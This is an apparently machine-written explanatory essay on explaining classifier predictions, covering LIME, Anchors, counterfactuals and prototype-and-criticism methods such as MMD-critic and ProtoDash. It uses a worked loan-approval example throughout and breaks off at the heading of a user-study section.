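# Using prototypes and boundary exceptions to complement explanations of a model's predictions

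## What an explanation of one prediction leaves out, and what an example can add

Explainable artificial intelligence aims to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Much of the field's work deals with classifiers, which assign an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers are too complicated to read through as a whole, so designers commonly explain one prediction at a time. A local explanation is an account of why a model made its prediction for one input, and is meant to hold for similar inputs too. It may be a short rule, a list of the features that mattered most, or a description of how the input would have had to differ to get a different prediction.

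Designers seldom state which other inputs an explanation of one prediction applies to. The scope of an explanation is the set of inputs for which a reader who relies on it would predict the model's output correctly. Outside that set, the explanation misleads. A common remedy is to show a few chosen examples next to the explanation, such as a typical case or a case that fits the explanation but gets the opposite prediction. What these examples can add depends on what the explanation left out, as a small invented model can show.

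### A loan model

Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands, and whether the applicant defaulted on a loan in the past year. Call income minus half of debt the score. The model approves applicants who score at least 20 and have no recent default. On a chart of income against debt for applicants without a recent default, the decision boundary (the border in the space of inputs where the model's predicted class changes) is the straight line where the score equals 20. Applicants with a recent default go on a second chart, where the model refuses everyone.

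An applicant with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and no default, or (50, 20) for short, scores 40 and gets the loan. The decision comes with the explanation "income above 40".

The applicant never sees the model's formula. Among people without a recent default, the model approves anyone whose debt is at most (2 × income) − 40, so someone with an income of 41 can owe up to 42 and someone with an income of 60 can owe up to 80. "Income above 40" is therefore a safe guide for everyone above that income who owes 40 or less and has not recently defaulted, but it is wrong for some of the others. The wording doesn't indicate either condition, and it doesn't cover people who earn less. Someone who earns 35, owes nothing and has no recent default also gets a loan, though many readers would take "above 40" for a threshold.

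### Weights, rules and counterfactuals

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) formally defines a local explanation as a simple model that imitates the classifier with low error inside a ball of radius *r* around the input. This definition requires a radius, but most explanations that people receive don't include one.

Take feature weights. The best-known method for producing them is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for a text by deleting words at random, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a handful of features to the classifier's outputs, and copies close to the original count for more in the fit. In symbols, it looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

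$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where *f* is the classifier, *x* the input, *z* an altered copy and *D* a distance. The user sees the weights in *g*. These can be very useful. One of the paper's classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and LIME revealed that it leaned on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either.

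The width σ determines what counts as local, and the weights can change completely with it. In the loan model, the point on the boundary nearest to (50, 20) is (34, 28), about 17.9 away. Within that distance, the model approves every copy that has no default. If σ is so narrow that only copies within that distance have much influence on the fit, income and debt get weights of practically zero, and all the weight falls on the default. With a wider σ, income gets a positive weight and debt a negative one. Both fits are correct, and a bar chart of either set of weights looks equally authoritative. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that one could estimate how faithful the linear fit is and show the user that estimate, but LIME does not require it.

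In *Anchors*, published two years later, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) themselves treated this as a defect, which they called "unclear coverage" because users cannot tell where a linear explanation stops applying. In their example, a model judges the sentiment of short reviews. LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will predict the wrong sentiment. They propose using a short rule instead, such as "if the text contains *not* and *bad*, the prediction is positive". Anyone can check whether a new sentence meets the condition. The rule's precision is the share of inputs meeting the condition that get the predicted class, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the condition.

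Even when we know where a rule applies, it can be wrong about some of the cases it covers. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) classes rules as "explicitly scoped" because each one marks out a region, then measures how uniform the model's predictions are inside that region. In census data on incomes, a loosely set rule for one man's prediction fitted 7,438 people, but the model gave 389 of them a different prediction from his. A stricter setting cut these exceptions to 35, but the rule then fitted only 1,690 people. Neither version of the rule identifies the exceptions. The share of exceptions also depends on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues remark that an explanation of an animal recogniser might reasonably ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

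A counterfactual is a version of the input, changed as little as possible, that gets a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to explain automated decisions without exposing the model's workings. For the approved applicant, the counterfactual is (34, 29) if we use whole thousands and leave the default entry unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that a counterfactual has an implicit scope: if it is the nearest input with a different prediction, every nearer input gets the same prediction as the original. But search programs usually return a fairly close point without guaranteeing that it is the closest. A program that altered only income would return (29, 20), which is 21 away. A user who inferred that every input less than 21 away gets the same prediction as the original would be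 wrong about (34, 29).

So the scope of an explanation has to be found separately. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) defines this problem as finding the largest box around the input within which a given explanation still meets a chosen standard of quality, using only queries to the model.

### Whether readers notice the gap

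Readers mostly draw conclusions beyond what an explanation covers, so leaving out its scope can do harm. Participants in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) were good at interpreting what an explanation specified but poor at recognising what it left unspecified. They were more likely to read too much into the kinds of explanation that were easier to understand.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) measured the effect with 316 people and a credit-scoring model. It uses "scope" more broadly, for the kinds of question an explanation can answer, but its questions included whether a finding about one applicant holds for others. The explanation did not answer six of the ten test questions, and for these the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only feature weights gave that response 28.7% of the time. A second group, who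 had practised with a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits, gave it 49.7% of the time. A third group, whose chatbot also supplied a complementary explanation that did answer the question, reached 65.7%. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% without the chatbot to 80.4% with its full version, so participants had not simply learned to say "cannot tell".

No group in that experiment got the complementary explanation without the statement of limits. The only evidence on that arrangement comes from interviews with nine people, and it is discouraging. Participants who saw three explanations side by side tended to pick a favourite and read the others as confirming it. Xuan and colleagues did not test prototypes or exceptions. Still, a loan applicant who thinks "income above 40" fully explains the decision could easily take a typical approved customer with an income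 of 55 as confirmation.

### What each instance adds

That typical customer is (55, 18), with a score of 46. It is a prototype, an instance chosen as typical of a class or data set by one of several selection methods. The user learns from it that the approved group consists mostly of people whose debt is about a third of their income. This is a weak hint about scope, because a person who owes 90 can tell that they do not much resemble the prototype, but not whether the difference matters.

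The user learns more from a pair of boundary instances, which lie close to the decision boundary on either side. The model approves (41, 40), with a score of 21, and refuses (41, 44), with a score of 19. Both instances have the same income, which is above 40, so the different decisions must be due to debt, which the explanation doesn't mention. The user also learns roughly where the debt limit is at that income. To learn that the limit rises with income, they would need a second pair, such as (60, 78), which the model approves, and (60, 82), which it refuses.

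The model refuses an applicant with an income of 70, no debt and a default in the past year. This applicant is an exception, an instance that fits the explanation but gets a different prediction from the one the explanation implies. Neither income nor debt can plausibly account for the refusal, so the user has reason to look at the default. But a user who sees only this instance might conclude that the model counts having no debt against applicants because they have no record of repaying any. Showing that the model approves the same applicant without the default would rule that out.

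These inferences assume that the model is reasonably simple. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the prediction alone leaves possible. They prove that, for decision trees of unlimited depth, several standard explanations of tabular data rule out nothing: the feature weights of SHAP (a method that divides a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory), rules with less than perfect precision, and counterfactuals that are not guaranteed to be the closest. Combining finitely many such explanations still rules out nothing, at least if the rules do not overlap. This is because a sufficiently flexible model can satisfy each explanation through its predictions in a tiny part of the input space and predict anything elsewhere.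 The same explanations become informative when the tree's depth has a known limit.

In the loan case, the pair (41, 40) and (41, 44) locates a single tipping point only if the decision changes just once between them. A very deep tree could refuse at a debt of 41, approve at 42 and refuse again at 43. Without further assumptions, the user learns only the model's prediction for each instance shown. Exceptions are therefore more informative than confirming cases. One exception proves that the explanation fails somewhere, however complicated the model is, while a prototype shows nothing about other applicants unless the user assumes that similar applicants get similar treatment.

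### Atypical, near the boundary, or contradicting the explanation

People often call the cases worth showing "edge cases", a term that doesn't distinguish between three separate properties. Suppose most of the lender's applicants earn between 30 and 80 and owe less than 50, while a smaller but familiar group owes about twice its income. None of the applicants below has a recent default.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Score | Prediction | Typical of the data | Near the boundary | Contradicts "income above 40" |
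|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (55, 18) | 46 | approve | yes | no | no |
| (400, 0) | 400 | approve | no | no | no |
| (41, 40) | 21 | approve | yes | yes | no |
| (45, 90) | 0 | refuse | yes | no | yes |
| (41, 44) | 19 | refuse | yes | yes | yes |

The applicant with an income of 400 is merely unusual, and the applicant at (41, 40) is close to the line. But the applicant who owes 90 is an ordinary customer far from approval, and the explanation is wrong about them.

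In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) draw part of this distinction for image and text classifiers. They measure how atypical an input is by how improbable it is under every class in the training data, and compare that with the model's confidence, which is low near the boundary. Typical and atypical inputs can each get confident or uncertain predictions. For example, a picture of a toy hog is unlike anything in the training data but gets a confident prediction, while a picture that could be either a hog or a comic book is typical enough but gets an uncertain one. At the same level of confidence, predictions for atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident.

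If an applicant is atypical, that is a reason to doubt the model, and if they are close to the boundary, that is a reason to double-check their figures. An example that contradicts the explanation doesn't necessarily count against the model. The explanation needs to be fixed, but the lender may still be right to refuse someone who defaulted last month.

Closeness to a boundary also depends on how one measures it. The applicant with an income of 70, no debt and a recent default has a score 50 above the minimum, which looks far from any boundary. But the model would approve this applicant if only the entry for the default changed, so the applicant is as close to approval as a rejected applicant can be when distance is the number of changed entries.

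### Kinds of example

*Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys explanations that use examples taken from the training data rather than generated. The simplest are similar examples, the training instances nearest to the input. A natural counterfactual is the nearest training instance with a different prediction. A semi-factual differs clearly from the input but has the same prediction, as in "even if your debt were 40 and your income 41, you would still get the loan". Influential instances are those whose removal from the training data would change the model most. Prototypes represent a class or the whole data set, and criticisms are instances from the parts of the data that the prototypes represent badly.

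With *h* for the model and *x* for the input, the survey writes the two contrasting types as mirror images:

$$\mathrm{CF}(x)=\underset{x':\,h(x')\neq h(x)}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x'), \qquad \mathrm{SF}(x)=\underset{x':\,h(x')=h(x)}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{dist}(x,x').$$

Taken literally, the second formula selects the farthest approved person in the table, who has an income of 400. The loan applicant at (50, 20) learns nothing from that example. Poché and colleagues therefore add that a semi-factual should lie close to the boundary and in the direction of the counterfactual, which again selects someone like (41, 40).

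The survey describes several weaknesses of these methods. Methods for retrieving similar examples do not always check that the model gives them the same prediction as the input. Most methods for choosing prototypes do not use the model at all, so their prototypes represent only the data. A straight line from a semi-factual to a counterfactual may cross the boundary more than once. Training data are often too sparse to contain a counterfactual that differs from the input in only one or two respects. A generated counterfactual can differ that little, but it may describe a person who could not exist.

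This taxonomy does not include exceptions. Its types depend on the input, the boundary, the training data or the training process, but an exception depends on an explanation, because it has to break a rule or some other statement. The applicant (41, 44) could serve as a natural counterfactual for (41, 40) regardless of what the lender said, but became an exception only when the lender wrote "income above 40".

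### The argument for combining methods

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, make a general case for using several kinds of explanation together on tabular data. They treat a model's inputs as points in a space. Feature importance identifies the axes that matter, but not the shape of the boundary or where the data lie. Counterfactuals show where the prediction changes, but possibly in a region with no real cases, such as the paper's example of a ten-year-old with a PhD. Prototypes show where the data lie, so a user can judge whether the training data included similar cases. They are also safer targets. An applicant with an income of 41 who reduces a debt of 44 to 42 reaches exactly the minimum score of 20, so a small setback would reverse the approval. Moving towards a prototype with an income of 55 and a debt of 18 would leave a margin above the minimum.

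Karolczak and Stefanowski argue for this but report no new experiment. Much of their argument draws on psychology, particularly the idea that people sort things by resemblance to a typical member of a category. They themselves describe the claimed cognitive benefits as "largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings".

The division into three is also less natural than the picture makes it look. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), a design framework for users without technical training, had already sorted explanations into features, examples and rules. It uses rules to describe the decision boundary and counts counterfactuals as examples. Karolczak and Stefanowski instead use counterfactuals to describe the boundary and leave rules out because, they argue, rules replace a complex boundary with coarse cuts parallel to the axes.

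That is a fair description of rules. "Income above 40" draws a straight line at one income, while the real boundary slopes with debt. But exceptions arise because rules are coarse, and a scheme without rules has no obvious place for them. The loan applicant could receive all three recommended pieces and still misjudge the default. A linear list of weights would show the default as a large negative number, which suggests that a large enough income makes up for it. No income does, and the user would first see a sign of this in the refused applicant with an income of 70 and no debt.

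## Typical cases and the cases they miss

A lender can show applicants a few typical customers chosen from thousands of records, but some customers will resemble none of them. Methods for finding typical cases are old. Poché and colleagues note that clustering algorithms such as *k*-medoids, which return an actual data point as the centre of each cluster, already supply prototypes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that people also need to see what the prototypes leave out. Their method, MMD-critic, selects prototypes and then looks for exceptions, called criticisms, among the remaining instances. It made this pairing standard, and developers of later methods still compare their results with MMD-critic's.

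In slides on the paper, Kim and colleagues explain that they pair prototypes with criticisms because people over-generalise, and criticisms are meant to counter this. The word "criticism" comes from statistics. Lloyd and Ghahramani suggested in 2015 that a statistical model could be checked by comparing real data with data the model generates and measuring where the two differ most, a technique described in *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017). MMD-critic makes the same comparison, with the prototypes in place of the generated data.

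### Selecting the prototypes

The method needs a kernel, a function *k* that scores how similar two instances are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which equals 1 for identical instances and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger γ makes it fall faster. For *n* data points *x* and *m* prototypes *z*, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (the MMD in the method's name) is

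$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the data, minus twice the average similarity between data and prototypes, plus the average similarity among the prototypes. It is zero if the prototypes are spread out in the same proportions as the data. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the most that a function's mean over the data can exceed its mean over the prototypes, among all functions up to a fixed size that can be built from the kernel.

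The first term is the same whatever prototypes one picks, so making the MMD small amounts to making the following score large:

$$J(S)=\underbrace{\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,z_j)}_{\text{relevance}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)}_{\text{redundancy}}.$$

Good prototypes resemble many data points but not each other.

Suppose there are nine points on a line, four at 0, four at 3 and one at 6, and γ is 1. Points in the same place have a similarity of 1, and points 3 apart have a similarity of exp(−9), or about 0.0001. A single prototype at 3 scores −0.111. One at 0 scores a hair less, because 3 has neighbours on both sides, and one at 6 scores −0.778. So the program takes a point at 3, then compares the candidates for a second prototype:

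| Second prototype | Relevance | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| another point at 3 | 0.889 | 1.000 | −0.111 |
| a point at 0 | 0.889 | 0.500 | 0.389 |
| the point at 6 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.056 |

The prototypes are therefore 3 and 0.

Greedy selection adds the best single point at each step. Choosing ten prototypes from a thousand points this way takes fewer than 10,000 score computations, whereas trying every combination is impractical because there are more than 10²³ of them. Greedy selection of *m* prototypes is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score if the score has three properties. The empty set must score zero, adding a point must never lower the score, and a point must never add more to a set than to a subset of it (submodularity, or diminishing returns). Under these conditions, adding all *m* members of the best set would close the gap between the current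 score and the best one, so at least one of them must close at least 1/*m* of it. Greedy selection does at least as well at every step, so after *m* steps at most (1 − 1/*m*)^*m* of the gap is left, which is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%.

Whether the MMD score has these properties depends on the kernel. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, the documentation for a software version of the method, states that the Gaussian kernel qualifies. Szabó (2017), *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, a set of slides named after the paper, works through the proof and shows that the kernel must be narrow enough that no two of the *n* points have a similarity above 1/(*n*³ + 2*n*² − 2*n* − 3), which is about one billionth for a thousand points. But when hardly any point resembles another, every selection of *m* points scores about 2/*n* − 1/*m*, so the theorem applies where the choice of points barely affects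 the score. The nine points break its conditions, since some coincide and the first prototype lowers the score from 0 to −0.111, but greedy selection still finds the best pair.

The practical evidence is more reassuring. Kim and colleagues used the prototypes to classify handwritten digits, giving each new digit the label of the most similar prototype. The error rate was similar to or lower than that of *k*-medoids and another established selection method.

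### Selecting the criticisms

With the prototypes fixed, the program computes the witness function at each remaining point:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}k(x,z_j).$$

Up to scaling, this function attains the maximum in the definition of the MMD. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. In the example, it is about −0.06 at 0 and at 3, because each place holds four ninths of the data but half of the prototypes. It is 0.11 at 6, which holds one ninth of the data and no prototypes, so the point at 6 is the criticism.

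A criticism can differ from an outlier, though the two are easily confused. A lone point far from everything else has a witness value of about 1/*n*, while each member of a tight group of *g* points that the prototypes missed has a value of about *g*/*n*. Among the lender's applicants, members of the familiar group who owe twice their income would rank well above the one person who earns 400.

If the program took only the points with the largest witness values, they might all come from the same missed group. The full objective for a set *C* of criticisms therefore includes a second term:

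$$\sum_{x\in C}|f(x)|+\log\det K_{C},$$

where *K*<sub>C</sub> is the table of similarities among the criticisms. For two criticisms with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². A similarity of 0.1 costs almost nothing (−0.01), a similarity of 0.9 costs 1.66, and two identical points can never both get in. Witness values lie between −1 and 1, so this is a heavy penalty.

The user chooses how many prototypes and criticisms to ask for, and this choice affects which points count as criticisms. If we ask for five prototypes in the example, the fifth is the point at 6, which is then no longer a criticism. If we keep two prototypes and ask for two criticisms, the second criticism is another of the points at 0, where there is already a prototype. It qualifies because the objective uses the absolute value of *f*, so slight over-representation counts too. A reader who sees it listed as a criticism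 would reasonably assume that it is unusual. Kim and colleagues list as future work the development of rules of thumb for choosing the two numbers.

Kim and colleagues ran the method on photographs of two dog breeds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Such pictures can correct a false impression of the breed, though several are odd because of the photographer or owner rather than the dog.

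### The pilot study

The digit test evaluated only the prototypes, so the quantitative evidence for criticisms comes from a pilot study with people. Participants saw six groups of related animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new image belonged to. Guessing would be right one time in six. In one condition, participants saw 100 images of each kind of animal. In the other three, they saw far fewer: a uniform random sample, prototypes alone, or prototypes with criticisms. These three displays had the same number of images, so including criticisms meant showing fewer prototypes. Every participant worked under all four conditions, in a balanced order, which keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison.

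| What participants saw | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Uniform random sample | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

The study had four participants, all men. The slides by Kim and colleagues give three, and a reading group's slides that reprint the paper's account of the study (Jitkrittum, 2017, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*) give "only 3-4". Four is the better figure because the paper states it explicitly and a balanced rotation of four conditions requires four people.

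Each of the four men answered 21 questions, three of them for practice, which leaves 72 answers in all, or about 18 per condition. Prototypes with criticisms led prototypes alone by about two correct answers, and the paper calls these two results "relatively similar". The lead over the random sample was larger, but still only about six answers, with wide variation. Participants also took about a third longer per question with criticisms than with prototypes alone. One participant said that the criticisms made it easier to find a group's defining features in the prototypes. This is a plausible account of how criticisms might help, since a dog in a hat indicates that a bare head is not a defining feature of the breed, but four people are too few to establish it.

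In the published reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (NIPS 2016), one reviewer points out that participants might have done just as well with criticisms chosen at random. The random-sample condition doesn't settle this, because it had no selected prototypes. Testing it would require a condition that showed prototypes together with a few random other images. If that had also produced 87.5%, the benefit would come from variety, and the witness function would be unnecessary. Another reviewer asked for a comparison with existing methods of finding outliers. Kim and colleagues listed such an experiment as future work, and the paper announced a larger user study.

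The task also differs from the one that matters for explanations, which is predicting what a model will output (simulatability). Participants predicted which kind of animal was in a photograph. No classifier's output was involved, so the study tested how well people learn a category from examples. Kim and colleagues call a method interpretable if a user can correctly and quickly predict its results, which sounds like simulatability, but the study did not measure it.

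Even so, *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data people should label, still cites the pilot as evidence that criticisms are useful. It suggests on that basis that atypical examples could help annotators work more accurately, but it does not test the idea.

### Later ways of choosing

Developers of later methods have mostly tested them on machines rather than people. *MARGIN* (2017) finds prototypes and criticisms jointly, by examining how sharply the MMD scores vary between neighbouring instances. To compare its criticisms with those of MMD-critic, its developers trained a classifier on each set and measured the error on new data. They reasoned that criticisms should make poor training data, since they are often boundary cases, outliers or members of thinly sampled regions. *MARGIN*'s criticisms gave significantly higher error and so counted as better. This is an odd standard for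 examples meant to inform people, because a set of mislabelled photographs would also do very well on it.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) changes MMD-critic by giving each prototype a non-negative weight. MMD-critic counts all prototypes equally, which makes small groups hard to represent. In the nine-point example, adding a third equal prototype makes the fit worse. The program picks a second point at 3, still leaves out 6, and the squared MMD rises from 0.019 to 0.074. ProtoDash picks 3, then 0, then 6, with weights of four ninths, four ninths and one ninth, and the squared MMD drops to zero.

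At each step, ProtoDash adds the point whose average similarity to the data most exceeds its weighted similarity to the prototypes chosen so far. This difference is a weighted version of the witness function. The next prototype is therefore the point that the current ones most under-represent, which is close to how MMD-critic defines a criticism. Gurumoorthy and colleagues so treat criticisms as the examples with the least weight, or those farthest from the prototypes. Readers who see a weight of one ninth beside the point at 6 learn that such cases exist and roughly how common they are, rather than only that the point is different, which is all they could learn from the label "criticism".

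The weights also remove the restrictive condition on the kernel, but diminishing returns then hold only approximately, and the guarantee weakens as the approximation gets worse. In tests on retail data, ProtoDash selected regular customers who best represented the members of a loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the largest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. The method had evidently found a real resemblance, but the result doesn't show that anyone understood the customers better. The evidence for ProtoDash's criticisms is its developers' impression that the zeros it chose looked more badly written than those MMD-critic chose.

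Another weakness is that the kernel barely distinguishes between large distances. With γ at 1, moving the ninth point from 6 to 60 would hardly change the MMD, because its similarity to every other point is practically zero in both cases. *SPOT a framework for selection of prototypes using optimal transport* replaces the MMD with the least total effort needed to move one distribution onto the other. This measure depends on the actual distances, and computing it also matches each prototype to the data points it represents.

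### From describing data to describing a model

None of the calculations so far used a model's predictions. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) therefore classes MMD-critic as a "before the model" method. An explanation of a model should change when the model does, but if MMD-critic worked from the applicants' incomes, debts and defaults, it would return the same prototypes and criticisms even if the lender replaced its model with one that approved everybody.

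The simplest remedy is to print the model's prediction next to each instance. The selection stays the same, but the reader can see that the model approves the typical applicant at (55, 18) and refuses the one at (45, 90), who belongs to the group with heavy debts. A more thorough remedy is to select within each predicted class, so that the prototypes are typical of the people the model approves. A variant of MMD-critic can be adapted for this. In the digit experiment, Kim and colleagues also used a kernel that sets the similarity of two images to zero unless they have the same true label. If the kernel used predicted labels instead, changing the model would change the groups and usually the prototypes.

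One can also change what counts as similar. A neural network turns its input into a series of internal representations, and the software that DEEL documents can run MMD-critic on one of these, such as the output of an image classifier's last convolutional layer. Two photographs are then similar if the network represents them similarly. The pilot study also used a network, which turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, but only to get a sensible measure of resemblance. To explain a classifier, one has to use a representation from that classifier. Even then, a layer may encode differences that don't affect the final prediction, so a criticism may get the same prediction as every prototype.

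In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) write that MMD-critic, whose three developers were all on the team, "has not been extended for explaining a model". They replace its kernel with one based on the gradient of the model's log-likelihood for an instance, which gives the direction in which training on that instance would push the model's parameters. Two instances count as similar if they push in similar directions. A greedy search then picks the training examples that best represent a chosen set of predictions.

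Khanna and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits and sometimes confused 4 and 9. The search picked 300 training images as most responsible for the network's errors on test images of these digits. Retraining without the top 50, 100 or 200 of them improved accuracy, while removing random images generally reduced it. Removing all 300 made accuracy fall again, probably because useful images went too. The selected examples therefore had a demonstrable connection with the model's behaviour, which MMD-critic's prototypes need not have. However, the search selected only prototypes, and Khanna and colleagues left criticisms of a model for future work.

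Even when the program works from the model's own representations, it picks criticisms because they are unlike the prototypes, whether or not they break the lender's rule, "income above 40". The refused applicant at (45, 90) happens to be unlike the prototypes and also break the rule. But the program may never select an applicant like the one with an income of 70, no debt and a recent default if the lender has few such applicants, or if they otherwise look like ordinary customers.

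## A rule shown with the cases it gets wrong

A more direct way to find exceptions to a rule such as "income above 40" is to run the model on inputs that satisfy the rule and keep those whose prediction differs from the rule's. These exceptions satisfy every condition of the rule, whereas a near miss breaks one. Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed as a replacement for linear explanations, finds such exceptions while searching for a rule. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, notes that researchers still widely use Anchors as a baseline.

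### Searching for a rule

Anchors tests candidate rules on altered versions of the input. For tables, it keeps the entries that the rule mentions and fills in the rest of the row from a randomly chosen record. For text, it keeps the words in the rule and swaps some of the others for similar words. Let *D* be the distribution of altered inputs, *D*(·|*A*) the same distribution restricted to inputs that satisfy rule *A*, *f* the model and *x* the original input. Then

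$$\mathrm{prec}(A)=P_{z\sim D(\cdot|A)}\big[f(z)=f(x)\big],\qquad \mathrm{cov}(A)=P_{z\sim D}\big[z \text{ satisfies } A\big].$$

A rule is an anchor if *x* satisfies it and its precision is at least a threshold τ, normally 95%. Among the anchors, the program selects the one with the largest coverage.

Take the approved loan applicant at (50, 20). Suppose that 60% of applicants earn more than 40, 80% owe at most 40, 4% have a recent default, and these three facts are independent of one another. Suppose also that half of the applicants who meet only one of the conditions on income and debt reach the minimum score. The candidate rules then compare as follows:

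| Rule for "approve" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 67.2% | 100% |
| no recent default | 70.0% | 96.0% |
| debt at most 40 | 76.8% | 80.0% |
| income above 40 | 86.4% | 60.0% |
| income above 40, no recent default | 90.0% | 57.6% |
| income above 40, debt at most 40 | 96.0% | 48.0% |
| all three conditions | 100% | 46.1% |

The simplest version of the search starts with no conditions and tries each condition that is true of the applicant. "Income above 40" gives the highest precision, so the program keeps it. The program then tries adding a second condition. "Debt at most 40" raises the precision to 96%, and the search stops.

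The program has to estimate these precisions by querying the model, and it tries to use as few queries as possible. It treats the choice among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each rule is like a slot machine with an unknown payout. At each step, it samples from the rule with the best estimate and from the rival whose precision could plausibly be the highest. It stops comparing them when the rival can no longer be better by more than a tolerance, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at ten percentage points. It then keeps sampling from the best-scoring rule until it is confident that the rule's precision is above or below 95%.

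Choosing one condition at a time can lead to a dead end, so the full version keeps the ten best rules at each length. It also discards any rule whose coverage is below that of the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions can only reduce coverage. The search always ends, since a rule that lists everything about the input is trivially an anchor. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) points out that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage, which can take a lot of computation. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) describes an early version of the method that also looked for the shortest anchor, on the grounds that short rules require less effort from readers.

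The statistical guarantee is that

$$P\big(\mathrm{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

with δ set to 5%. There are two separate figures of 95% here. The first is the precision a rule must have. The second is the confidence that it really has this precision, given that the program saw only a finite sample. The guarantee is about inputs drawn from *D*, so it doesn't extend to real applicants unless they resemble the altered ones. Users of Alibi, a software library from the company Seldon, should also check the precision it reports. According to Alibi's documentation of the method, some inputs have no rule that meets the threshold, and the software then returns one that falls short.

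### One input in twenty

If a rule has a precision of 95%, one in twenty sampled inputs that fit it is an exception, which can be a lot of people. The census rule with 389 exceptions among 7,438 people had a precision of 94.8%.

Exceptions also tend to cluster in particular groups. In the loan example, the rule "income above 40, debt at most 40" is right about everyone without a recent default and wrong about everyone with one. An applicant who defaulted last month and reads "96% precision" would expect good odds, but has no chance of approval. The condition "no recent default" would have shown them that the rule didn't apply to them, but the search never added it because the rule had already passed the precision threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the search would have added the condition, and coverage would have fallen by about two points.

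A stricter threshold can also produce a rule that covers very few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man whom a model predicts to earn more than $50,000 a year, with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his record reverses the prediction, and his anchor needs nine of a possible twelve conditions. Readers can tell from the anchor that he is close to the decision boundary, but it applies to hardly anyone else.

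The alternative is to keep the shorter rule and show some of its exceptions. The Alibi documentation states that each explanation comes with examples that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction, "to give the user a sense of where the anchor fails". The library's source code calls them "covered_false", and Seldon's reference page for anchor explanations describes an option that returns only these examples.

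For the loan rule, the list would contain applicants with various incomes and debts who all have a recent default. Because their debts differ, a reader who sees the list is much less likely to blame the refusals on a lack of debt than one who sees only the applicant with an income of 70. The list has to come from a fairly large sample, because if 4% of inputs are exceptions, a sample of ten will contain none about two-thirds of the time.

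Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* demonstrates the lists on a film review, "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid exercise in style and mystification", which a simple classifier rates as negative. In one run, a language model suggested the replacement words, and the resulting rule, that reviews containing "exercise", "flashy" and "opaque" are negative, had a precision of 95%. The software listed seven exceptions. In six of them, the language model had replaced "vapid" with "enjoyable", "imaginative", "challenging" or "rigorous". A reader can infer that "vapid", which the rule omits, contributed to the negative rating.

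Readers also need the examples that agree with the rule. Some of these replace "vapid" with a compliment too, such as "creative" or "expressive", and are still negative. Someone who saw only the exceptions could easily conclude that any compliment in that position makes the review positive.

### The user study

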